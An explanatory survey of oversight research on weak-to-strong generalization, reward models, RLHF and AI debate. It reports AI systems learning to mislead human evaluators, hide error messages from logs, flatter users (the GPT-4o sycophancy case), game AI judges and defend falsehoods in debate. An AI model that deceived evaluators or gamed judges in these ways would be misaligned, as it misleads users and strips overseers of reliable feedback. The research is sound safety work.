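A reward model might avoid some of its judges' errors if it has already learned a good deal about the subject. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. The researchers hoped that the larger model, or student, would learn from the labels which task to perform, then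 use its own knowledge to perform it.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which EleutherAI's *weak to strong* defines as follows:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model when trained on correct labels. PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including the errors, has a PGR of zero.

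The students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But students usually recovered only about 10% of it on the task that matters most here, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, agreeing with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR on the preference task by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

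In further experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of error. Students did substantially better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a simple model that the students could reproduce exactly. Students also learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than a weak model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, which made it trivial to copy, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

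Later theory explains this pattern by what the student can represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which students outperform their supervisors because they cannot fit the supervisors' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, such as stopping training before the student learns the errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with simple linear students. In two situations the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better than its supervisors when it cannot represent most of their error, and otherwise can do worse. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data is not always enough to choose the right supervisor, because two situations that look identical without correct labels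 can require opposite choices.

More labels from the same supervisor may not help either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that learn from misleading patterns, such as cows usually appearing in pastures and camels in deserts. A student trained on enough of the supervisor's labels always does better than the supervisor if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are as common in the data the supervisor labels as in the data it learned from. If the proportions differ, the student may not do better, however many labels it receives.

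The supervisors in Burns and colleagues' main experiments had learned from correct labels, so following their general tendency gave students a good start. Following a judge who was wrong more often than right across the whole task would not, and a student that could identify the right answers could use that ability to give wrong ones more reliably. If the judge is usually wrong on only some parts of the task, it matters how well the student can predict which parts. Larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but those errors came from small language models and seem to have been hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, so such models may copy more of a human judge's errors.

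## How can training turn a good judge into one worse than random?

Training can go wrong even when the reward model exactly reproduces a good judge's verdicts. Training for approval leaves mostly the mistakes that the judge misses, as in the earlier example of the buried slips.

### Selection for approval

Suppose a judge approves 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 70% of an AI system's answers are right. The judge's accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 70% = 80.5%, and J is 0.85 − 0.30 = +0.55. But the judge approves one rare kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. Developers train the system to win approval until half of its answers are right and the other half are wrong answers of that kind. The judge has not changed, but accuracy is now 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%, and J is 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10. The approval rate has risen from 68.5% to 90%, so developers who look only at approval will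 think the system has improved.

We can follow this step by step in an idealised model of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favours responses with higher reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reward is the judge's approval rate, and the rare kind makes up 2% of all answers at the start.

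| β | Right answers | Rare wrong answers | Other wrong answers | Judge's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2% | 28% | 80.5% | +0.55 |
| 5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 81% | +0.11 |
| 10 | 93% | 7% | 0% | 79% | −0.09 |
| 20 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 71% | −0.10 |
| 35.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 45% | −0.10 |

Training helps at first because it removes the ordinary mistakes that the judge catches. The share of right answers, *p*, peaks at about 94% and then falls. As β increases, *p* changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)J, so it rises while J is positive, peaks when J crosses zero, and falls once J is negative.

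This is hard to see from the judge's accuracy, which is still 79% at β = 10, almost the same as at the start, even though J is already negative. The judge scores well because most answers at that point are right and it approves most answers, but it is slightly more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one.

The reversal would not happen if the judge approved the rare kind of error 80% of the time instead of 95%, because further training would then favour right answers. The reversal also requires the system to produce the error at least occasionally, because otherwise training has nothing to select.

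Judges seem to approve many wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, when a single AI argued for its answer, the AI judges erred mostly by approving wrong answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers tended to trust fluent, well-organised ones and had trouble noticing contradictions in them.

More capable systems can cause a similar shift without training for approval. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had the same AI judges check answers from weaker and stronger models. When the model was stronger, the judges recognised correct answers about as well or better, but rejected a much smaller share of wrong ones, apparently because stronger models contradict themselves less. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a judge may see better work overall but find it harder to spot the remaining errors.

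### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

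The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was fitted to people's assessments of arguments about such passages, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

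| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

(The approval figures cover questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Their accuracy fell in all three settings but dropped below 50% in only one. Assuming about half of the reading answers were right, J fell from +0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward and from +0.18 to +0.04 with the general reward. Assuming about 35% of the programs were right, J for programming fell from roughly +0.4 to +0.1.

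The negative J doesn't depend much on the assumption about the reading answers. If evaluators approved 65.1% of all wrong answers, their accuracy of 41.5% means J is negative unless the model was right less than about 22% of the time. The model could have been right 50% of the time by guessing.

The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence for a decline. With one verdict on each of 250 questions, the 95% interval for the 41.5% runs from about 35% to 48%. The researchers also sampled some kinds of question more heavily and corrected for it afterwards, which makes the true interval wider. They counted "not sure" as disapproval, which would lower J if people were unsure more often about right answers than about wrong ones. But splitting the unsure verdicts evenly between approval and disapproval would raise J to zero only if people had been unsure about right answers 34 percentage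 points more often.

Carelessness does not explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71%, 76% and 90% in the three settings), so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

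Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

The evaluators' comments are consistent with training having selected for approval. Before training, the model often argued for both answers at once, or wrote programs that failed the evaluator's first test. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried. One evaluator was completely confident in a program that had passed four of their tests but passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

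### Was the training realistic?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they argue that faults in the training setup probably explain much of the effect.

The most serious faults concern the reading task. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model's input did not include the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Arguing more convincingly was almost the only way for the model to increase its reward.

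Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they don't know whether people became better or worse at judging the retrained model.

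They found smaller faults in the programming task. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique on the forum LessWrong. They say many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long sources either.

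The critique is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but a weaker one to the measurements of the evaluators, who had the passage and still approved many more wrong answers after training. The two sets of results are consistent if training for approval does most harm when the system can't easily earn approval by being right. Cutting the passages created that situation artificially, but any task too hard for the system would also create it.

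Later experiments have found similar effects in newer models, though with AI judges instead of people. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model to satisfy three AI judges at once. The judges accepted 41% of its wrong answers before training and 73% after, while its true accuracy did not change. A measure of how well the judges separated right from wrong answers fell from 0.357 to 0.061, which is barely better than random.

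*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems. The model's accuracy stayed flat when an AI judge gave the reward but rose by about 5 percentage points when the reward was based on the correct answers. In one answer, the model worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. An even smaller model showed no clear improvement under either reward, so the judge is not always the reason accuracy stays flat.

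Rewarding persuasion directly has a larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model was rewarded only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the number of claims it made up rose from about one per game to more than six.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The reward model in the reading task scored answers about a passage without access to the passage itself. People are in a similar position when they can't see most of an AI system's work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only some of what the system did.

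In the simplest example, an AI assistant can install up to two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. Installing the first earns 1 point. The assistant can then stop or try to install the second, which earns 10 more points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can also hide the error message from a failed attempt, but then it loses 6 points instead of 5.

Let the second installation succeed half the time. When the log mentions only the first installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant stopped there and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 6) = 0.4 points. This gives the following averages:

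| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first installation | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tries the second and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Training on this feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though showing them is better. The evaluator can often still tell a success from a failure, because successes appear in the log. But when comparing a visible failure with a hidden one, the evaluator will usually prefer the hidden one, which is worse, so J is negative on those comparisons.

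More suspicion would solve this problem, but it can cause a different one. With these values, the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure. But suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the first. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4 points. The same evaluator values trying openly at −2.5 points, even though the attempt usually fails, so training teaches the assistant to try the second installation when it shouldn't.

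Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, in which the evaluator overestimates the system's work by more than before. They call the second overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to look better. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that, if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, at least one of the two must occur whenever feedback based on partial information leads training away from the best behaviour.

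The proof assumes that evaluators choose fairly sensibly given what they believe, and that training has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, evaluators' errors come from missing information, so studying the same log more carefully would not remove them.

### Sycophancy

Even people who can see everything relevant may prefer an answer for reasons other than its correctness. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief on a substantial minority of prompts. They also tested the effect of selecting for high reward by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one.

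On the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement, choosing from more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake. On the other prompts, it made the chosen one more likely to correct the user. An average over all prompts would partly hide these opposite effects of optimisation.

The average reward also becomes a poorer guide as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring responses that agree with a false belief can come to dominate even if corrections score higher on average, much as the rare wrong answers did in the first example. Training changes little, though, if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief.

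The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

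OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not publish how often users approved correct and incorrect answers, so we cannot calculate J for this case. The case does show that approval can rise while behaviour gets worse by the developer's own standards. User ratings may be especially prone to this because the rater usually wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent annotators, since people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

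Other chatbots were also easy to sway. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how models respond when a user disputes their answer. A casual, confident objection persuaded them 84.5% of the time, but the correction rate was only 17.1%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this tendency to give in came from training on human preferences.

### What can prevent the reversal, and when it fails

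Stopping early works if the system improves before it gets worse. In the first example, a developer who stopped at β = 6 would have a system that was right 94% of the time. But the approval rate keeps rising after that, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. To find the peak in accuracy, the developer needs some answers they know to be right or wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, correctness barely improved, so there was probably no good point to stop.

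Most RLHF already includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, this penalty keeps β finite, so it works much like stopping training early. A stronger penalty limits how far the system can move towards errors that the judge approves, but also how much it can improve. It doesn't change the direction of training, so if the reward favours agreement with a false belief on average, even weak optimisation increases agreement. The penalty also only keeps the system close to the original model, which may not be honest itself. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that one common training method produced honest models if the penalty was strong enough or the lie detector accurate enough, and often deceptive ones otherwise.

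Developers can also collect fresh labels on what the system produces during training. If the reward model overrates nonsense that any person would reject, a few new labels will correct it. But new labels don't help if the people giving them make the same error. In the first example, the judge would approve 95% of the rare wrong answers in every new batch. The users who tested GPT-4o's update before its release gave fresh feedback, and they liked the update. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, even a judge that played no part in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers afterwards, up from 56%.

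Automatic checks are the most reliable safeguard if they test what matters. A fluent explanation cannot change the result of a complete set of tests for a program, but an incomplete set can miss errors. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was an automatic check consisting of two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed such tests without being correct.

Checks for deception rather than errors may not transfer between systems. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

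An AI judge can do much better if it solves the problem itself before comparing its answer with the other system's. In a small test, one judge approved only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. This requires a judge that can solve the problem, and no such judge is available for the tasks where oversight is hardest.

Making the judge stricter is simpler, but it can lead models to withhold answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), training with AI judges at their usual threshold taught models between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the models then declined to answer between 20 and 44 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answers.

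## Does debate help a judge who starts out wrong?

In most of the training experiments described so far, the judge heard only from the system under evaluation. Debate adds an opponent, but this helps only if the judge recognises a good objection. In experiments with people, debate has raised average accuracy. People who began with a false belief about the subject also improved, but their accuracy was still slightly below 50%.

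### The premise that lies are easy to refute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to win arguments in front of a human judge. In their zero-sum version of debate, each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, two systems that argue as well as they can should both end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

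Supporters' best argument that debate helps a judge who starts out wrong involves questions that can be broken into small pieces. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge has no way to check. Alice must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. After about 20 rounds of halving, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, so the judge's initial opinion of the total doesn't matter.

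Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, three chosen by each program. It identified 59% of the digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest program on 89% of the images. Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the classifier's errors on random pixels were more scattered. This is probably because the programs could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one couldn't correct the judge by showing the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

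A judge's existing beliefs could create the same difficulty. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not to rebut it. Irving and colleagues discuss this as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion. They expect skilled debaters to learn to influence this bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

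### What debaters learn if the false side usually wins

Suppose that a question has one true answer and one tempting false one. Write *w* for the probability that the judge picks the true side when both sides argue their best. If the debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time. A debater's chances of winning are then:

| | Opponent defends the truth | Opponent defends the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
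| Defend the truth | 50% | *w* |
| Defend the falsehood | 1 − *w* | 50% |

Whatever the opponent does, a debater does better arguing for the truth if *w* is 60% and for the falsehood if *w* is 40%. The judge's J on these debates is 2*w* − 1, so debaters learn to give the true answer when J is positive and the false one when J is negative.

A judge only slightly worse than random is enough to make both debaters defend the same falsehood. With *w* at 49%, defending the falsehood raises a debater's chances of winning by only one percentage point, but a system that trains for long enough will learn to do so. The judge would have picked the truth in 49% of debates where one side defended it, but now hears no one argue for it.

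*w* can also differ between questions, so the same debaters might learn to be honest about arithmetic and dishonest about history. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical treatment, also accepts that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer in some debates. In the original proposal, judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), this rule would stop the best debaters from ever lying if lies are easier to refute than truths. The rule doesn't help when the judge mistakes the true statement for the lie.

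### People with true and false beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested this situation using their materials on little-known technologies. They analysed 507 decisions, each by a different person recruited online who had agreed not to look anything up. Participants first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two narrower statements on the same topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Participants in the consultancy condition questioned a single copy instead of reading a debate.

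| Method and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | −0.60 | −0.11 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | −0.25 | −0.31 |
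| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | +0.03 | −0.03 |

The improvement under debate is statistically significant for the whole group (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but not for either half separately. The change under consultancy could easily be due to chance.

The judges who scored 41.3% before the debate were not reliably worse than random. They gave 38 correct answers out of 92, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 51%, and a group that guessed would get 38 or fewer right about 6% of the time. Two other groups in the study also answered the same question before and after reading a debate, then went on to a discussion. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5%, close to chance, to 58.6% after the debate. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points in the table.

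Before any intervention, people with a false general belief scored below chance. Across all five of the study's human experiments, they gave the right answer 67 times out of 223, or 30% (J = −0.40). The low score was partly by design, because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false belief and then sorted people by what they believed. The result shows that one false belief can reverse a person's verdicts on related questions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens outside an experiment.

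Debate moved these people towards the truth, but that could happen in two ways. It might help them see which side is right, or it might merely shake their confidence, so that they change some answers more or less at random. Because most of their answers were wrong, random changes would improve their score as well. The two can be told apart by comparing how often people dropped a wrong answer with how often they dropped a right one. Pooling the three groups gives:

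| General belief | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| True | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| False | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

People with a true belief were three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, so debate clearly helped them tell the statements apart. Those with a false belief abandoned both kinds at similar rates. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, but changing the same number of answers at random would have raised it to 42%. Forty right answers are too few to rule out a real difference, but there is little evidence here that debate helped mistaken judges recognise the truth rather than just making them less sure of a falsehood.

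People changed more answers with consultancy than with debate, but to no benefit. With consultancy, they abandoned 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 with debate.

Among people who had read a debate on their question, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, unlike in the experiment on synthetic faces. Keeping only the verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold.

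Another group read a debate on one narrow point and then answered a question about a different point in the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. If debate had changed their general belief, it should have helped with the new question too, and Carro and colleagues think the result suggests it did. But the interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also consistent with guessing.

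### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. After the experiments ended, they formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and took the majority vote as each group's verdict. These verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest in the study.

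The averages don't show how much the groups differed. When most members held the true belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 83.3% of the time. When most held the false belief, it was right only 41.7% of the time, or 44.4% with weighted votes, which is about as often as a single judge who held the false belief. Voting therefore raised the average mainly by improving the results of groups in which most members held the true belief, as one would expect from the mathematics of majority voting.

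Discussing the debate afterward did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, and after the discussion it was 62%. In another experiment, each person deliberated with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy went from 50% to 54% after the debate and to 57% after the deliberation, but chance could explain each of these changes. Average confidence rose by about five points during each kind of discussion.

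### AI judges that were told what to believe

Most debates used in training would have an AI judge. Because AI models already knew most of the facts in these debates, Carro and colleagues gave them a true or a false general belief in their instructions. Judges with the false belief then started far below chance:

| AI judge with false belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
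| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But its accuracy also fell from 14.7% to 5.6% when the question after the debate concerned a different point in the same topic, and that fall is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). Copies of the model that started with the true belief became more accurate in both experiments. Debate seems to have pushed this judge further towards whatever it already believed, perhaps because each debate contained arguments for both beliefs and the judge gave more weight to those supporting its own.

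Consultancy had the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% with the true one. If a judge sometimes defers to the only advocate, its accuracy will move towards 50% from either direction, because that advocate is right half the time. This deference, rather than better understanding, probably explains why the mistaken judges did better under consultancy than under debate.

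These results may be weak evidence of how mistaken people respond to debate. A model that can answer correctly but has instructions to believe a wrong answer is partly playing a role. Its instructions also included changing its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and models may have handled these conflicting instructions differently. Debate did not reliably help without such instructions either. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

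Discussions among AI judges gave some evidence against the premise that truth has the advantage. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a wrong minority. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and those in a wrong minority 27.8%. Whether discussion favours the correct answer can therefore depend on which models are on the panel.

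### Claims about COVID-19

The technologies in Carro and colleagues' study were obscure, so few participants probably cared much about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject people had strong opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and participants could question them between rounds. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

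Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% under debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% under consultancy. The sceptics were almost as accurate as the others before the debates (62% against 64%) and improved by the same amount. Their general outlook evidently did not reverse their verdicts on specific claims, so the experiment mostly tested judges who began with a positive J.

The average for consultancy combines two very different results:

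| Side the consultant argued | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

People rejected only 37.4% of the wrong positions, far below a coin flip. But they accepted 83.9% of the correct positions and 62.6% of the wrong ones, so J, the difference between those two rates, was +0.21. The experiments on AI explanations showed the same pattern. After the debates, J rose to +0.40.

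Truth had some advantage even when only one side spoke. Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of the people who initially disagreed with them, while consultants who were wrong persuaded 51%. This supports a weak form of Irving and colleagues' premise, though the people who disagreed with a true claim may have differed from those who disagreed with a false one.

Comparing people's first and final answers shows where debate's advantage came from:

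| Experiment and method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

(Carro and colleagues' figures for debate cover the three pooled groups.)

In both studies, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy, where the judge hears from a lone adviser. Debate was better because people who were already right were much less likely to be talked out of their answers. This advantage matters most to judges who are usually right. An adviser who is always honest would do better than either. The consultant in Rahman and colleagues' experiment corrected 75% of wrong first answers when it argued for the truth, but nobody can know in advance that an adviser will be honest.

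Strongly held errors were the hardest to correct. Debate corrected 62% of the errors that people had held with low confidence, but 33% of those held with at least 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of these high-confidence errors, though the difference from debate could be chance.

### When one side uses biased rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway a verdict when the evidence stays the same. Each of the 369 participants read an AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric meant to exploit a known bias in human judgement. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

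If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects could roughly cancel, leaving a judge who is easier to distract but still leans the right way. The judge might become worse than random, though, if the debater with the facts on its side relies on them while its opponent relies on rhetoric. A judge who would otherwise pick the true side 57.6% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, would pick it only 49% of the time if the shift were the same size, which is just low enough to make lying the better strategy by the earlier reasoning about *w*.

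The shift could be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates whose rhetoric had already swayed at least one AI judge. Training could also make it larger, since no system in the experiment had learned from practice what persuades human judges.

### Debate as a training signal

In the experiments with human judges, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. The original proposal was to train debaters on the verdicts, but early attempts were disappointing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training language models to debate made their judges more accurate.

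*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* ran a more modest test of whether debate would give better rewards for training, without doing the training. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could choose its side, so neither debater had to defend a position it judged false. The paper compared debate with open consultancy for five pairs of debater and judge, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 points for three pairs but made no clear difference for the other two.

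Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the three judge-critic pairs that met both conditions, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairs, the judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

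In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out the full training. A Gemini model learned to solve hard mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw criticism from a second copy of the Gemini model, which received whatever reward the solver did not. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

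Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned tricks such as adding comments that imitated the judge. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which always has the same sign as J, fell steadily. With a critic, this correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7% compared with 72.6%), while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Holding accuracy near its peak matters more in practice than the slightly higher peak, because it removes the need to stop training at the right moment.

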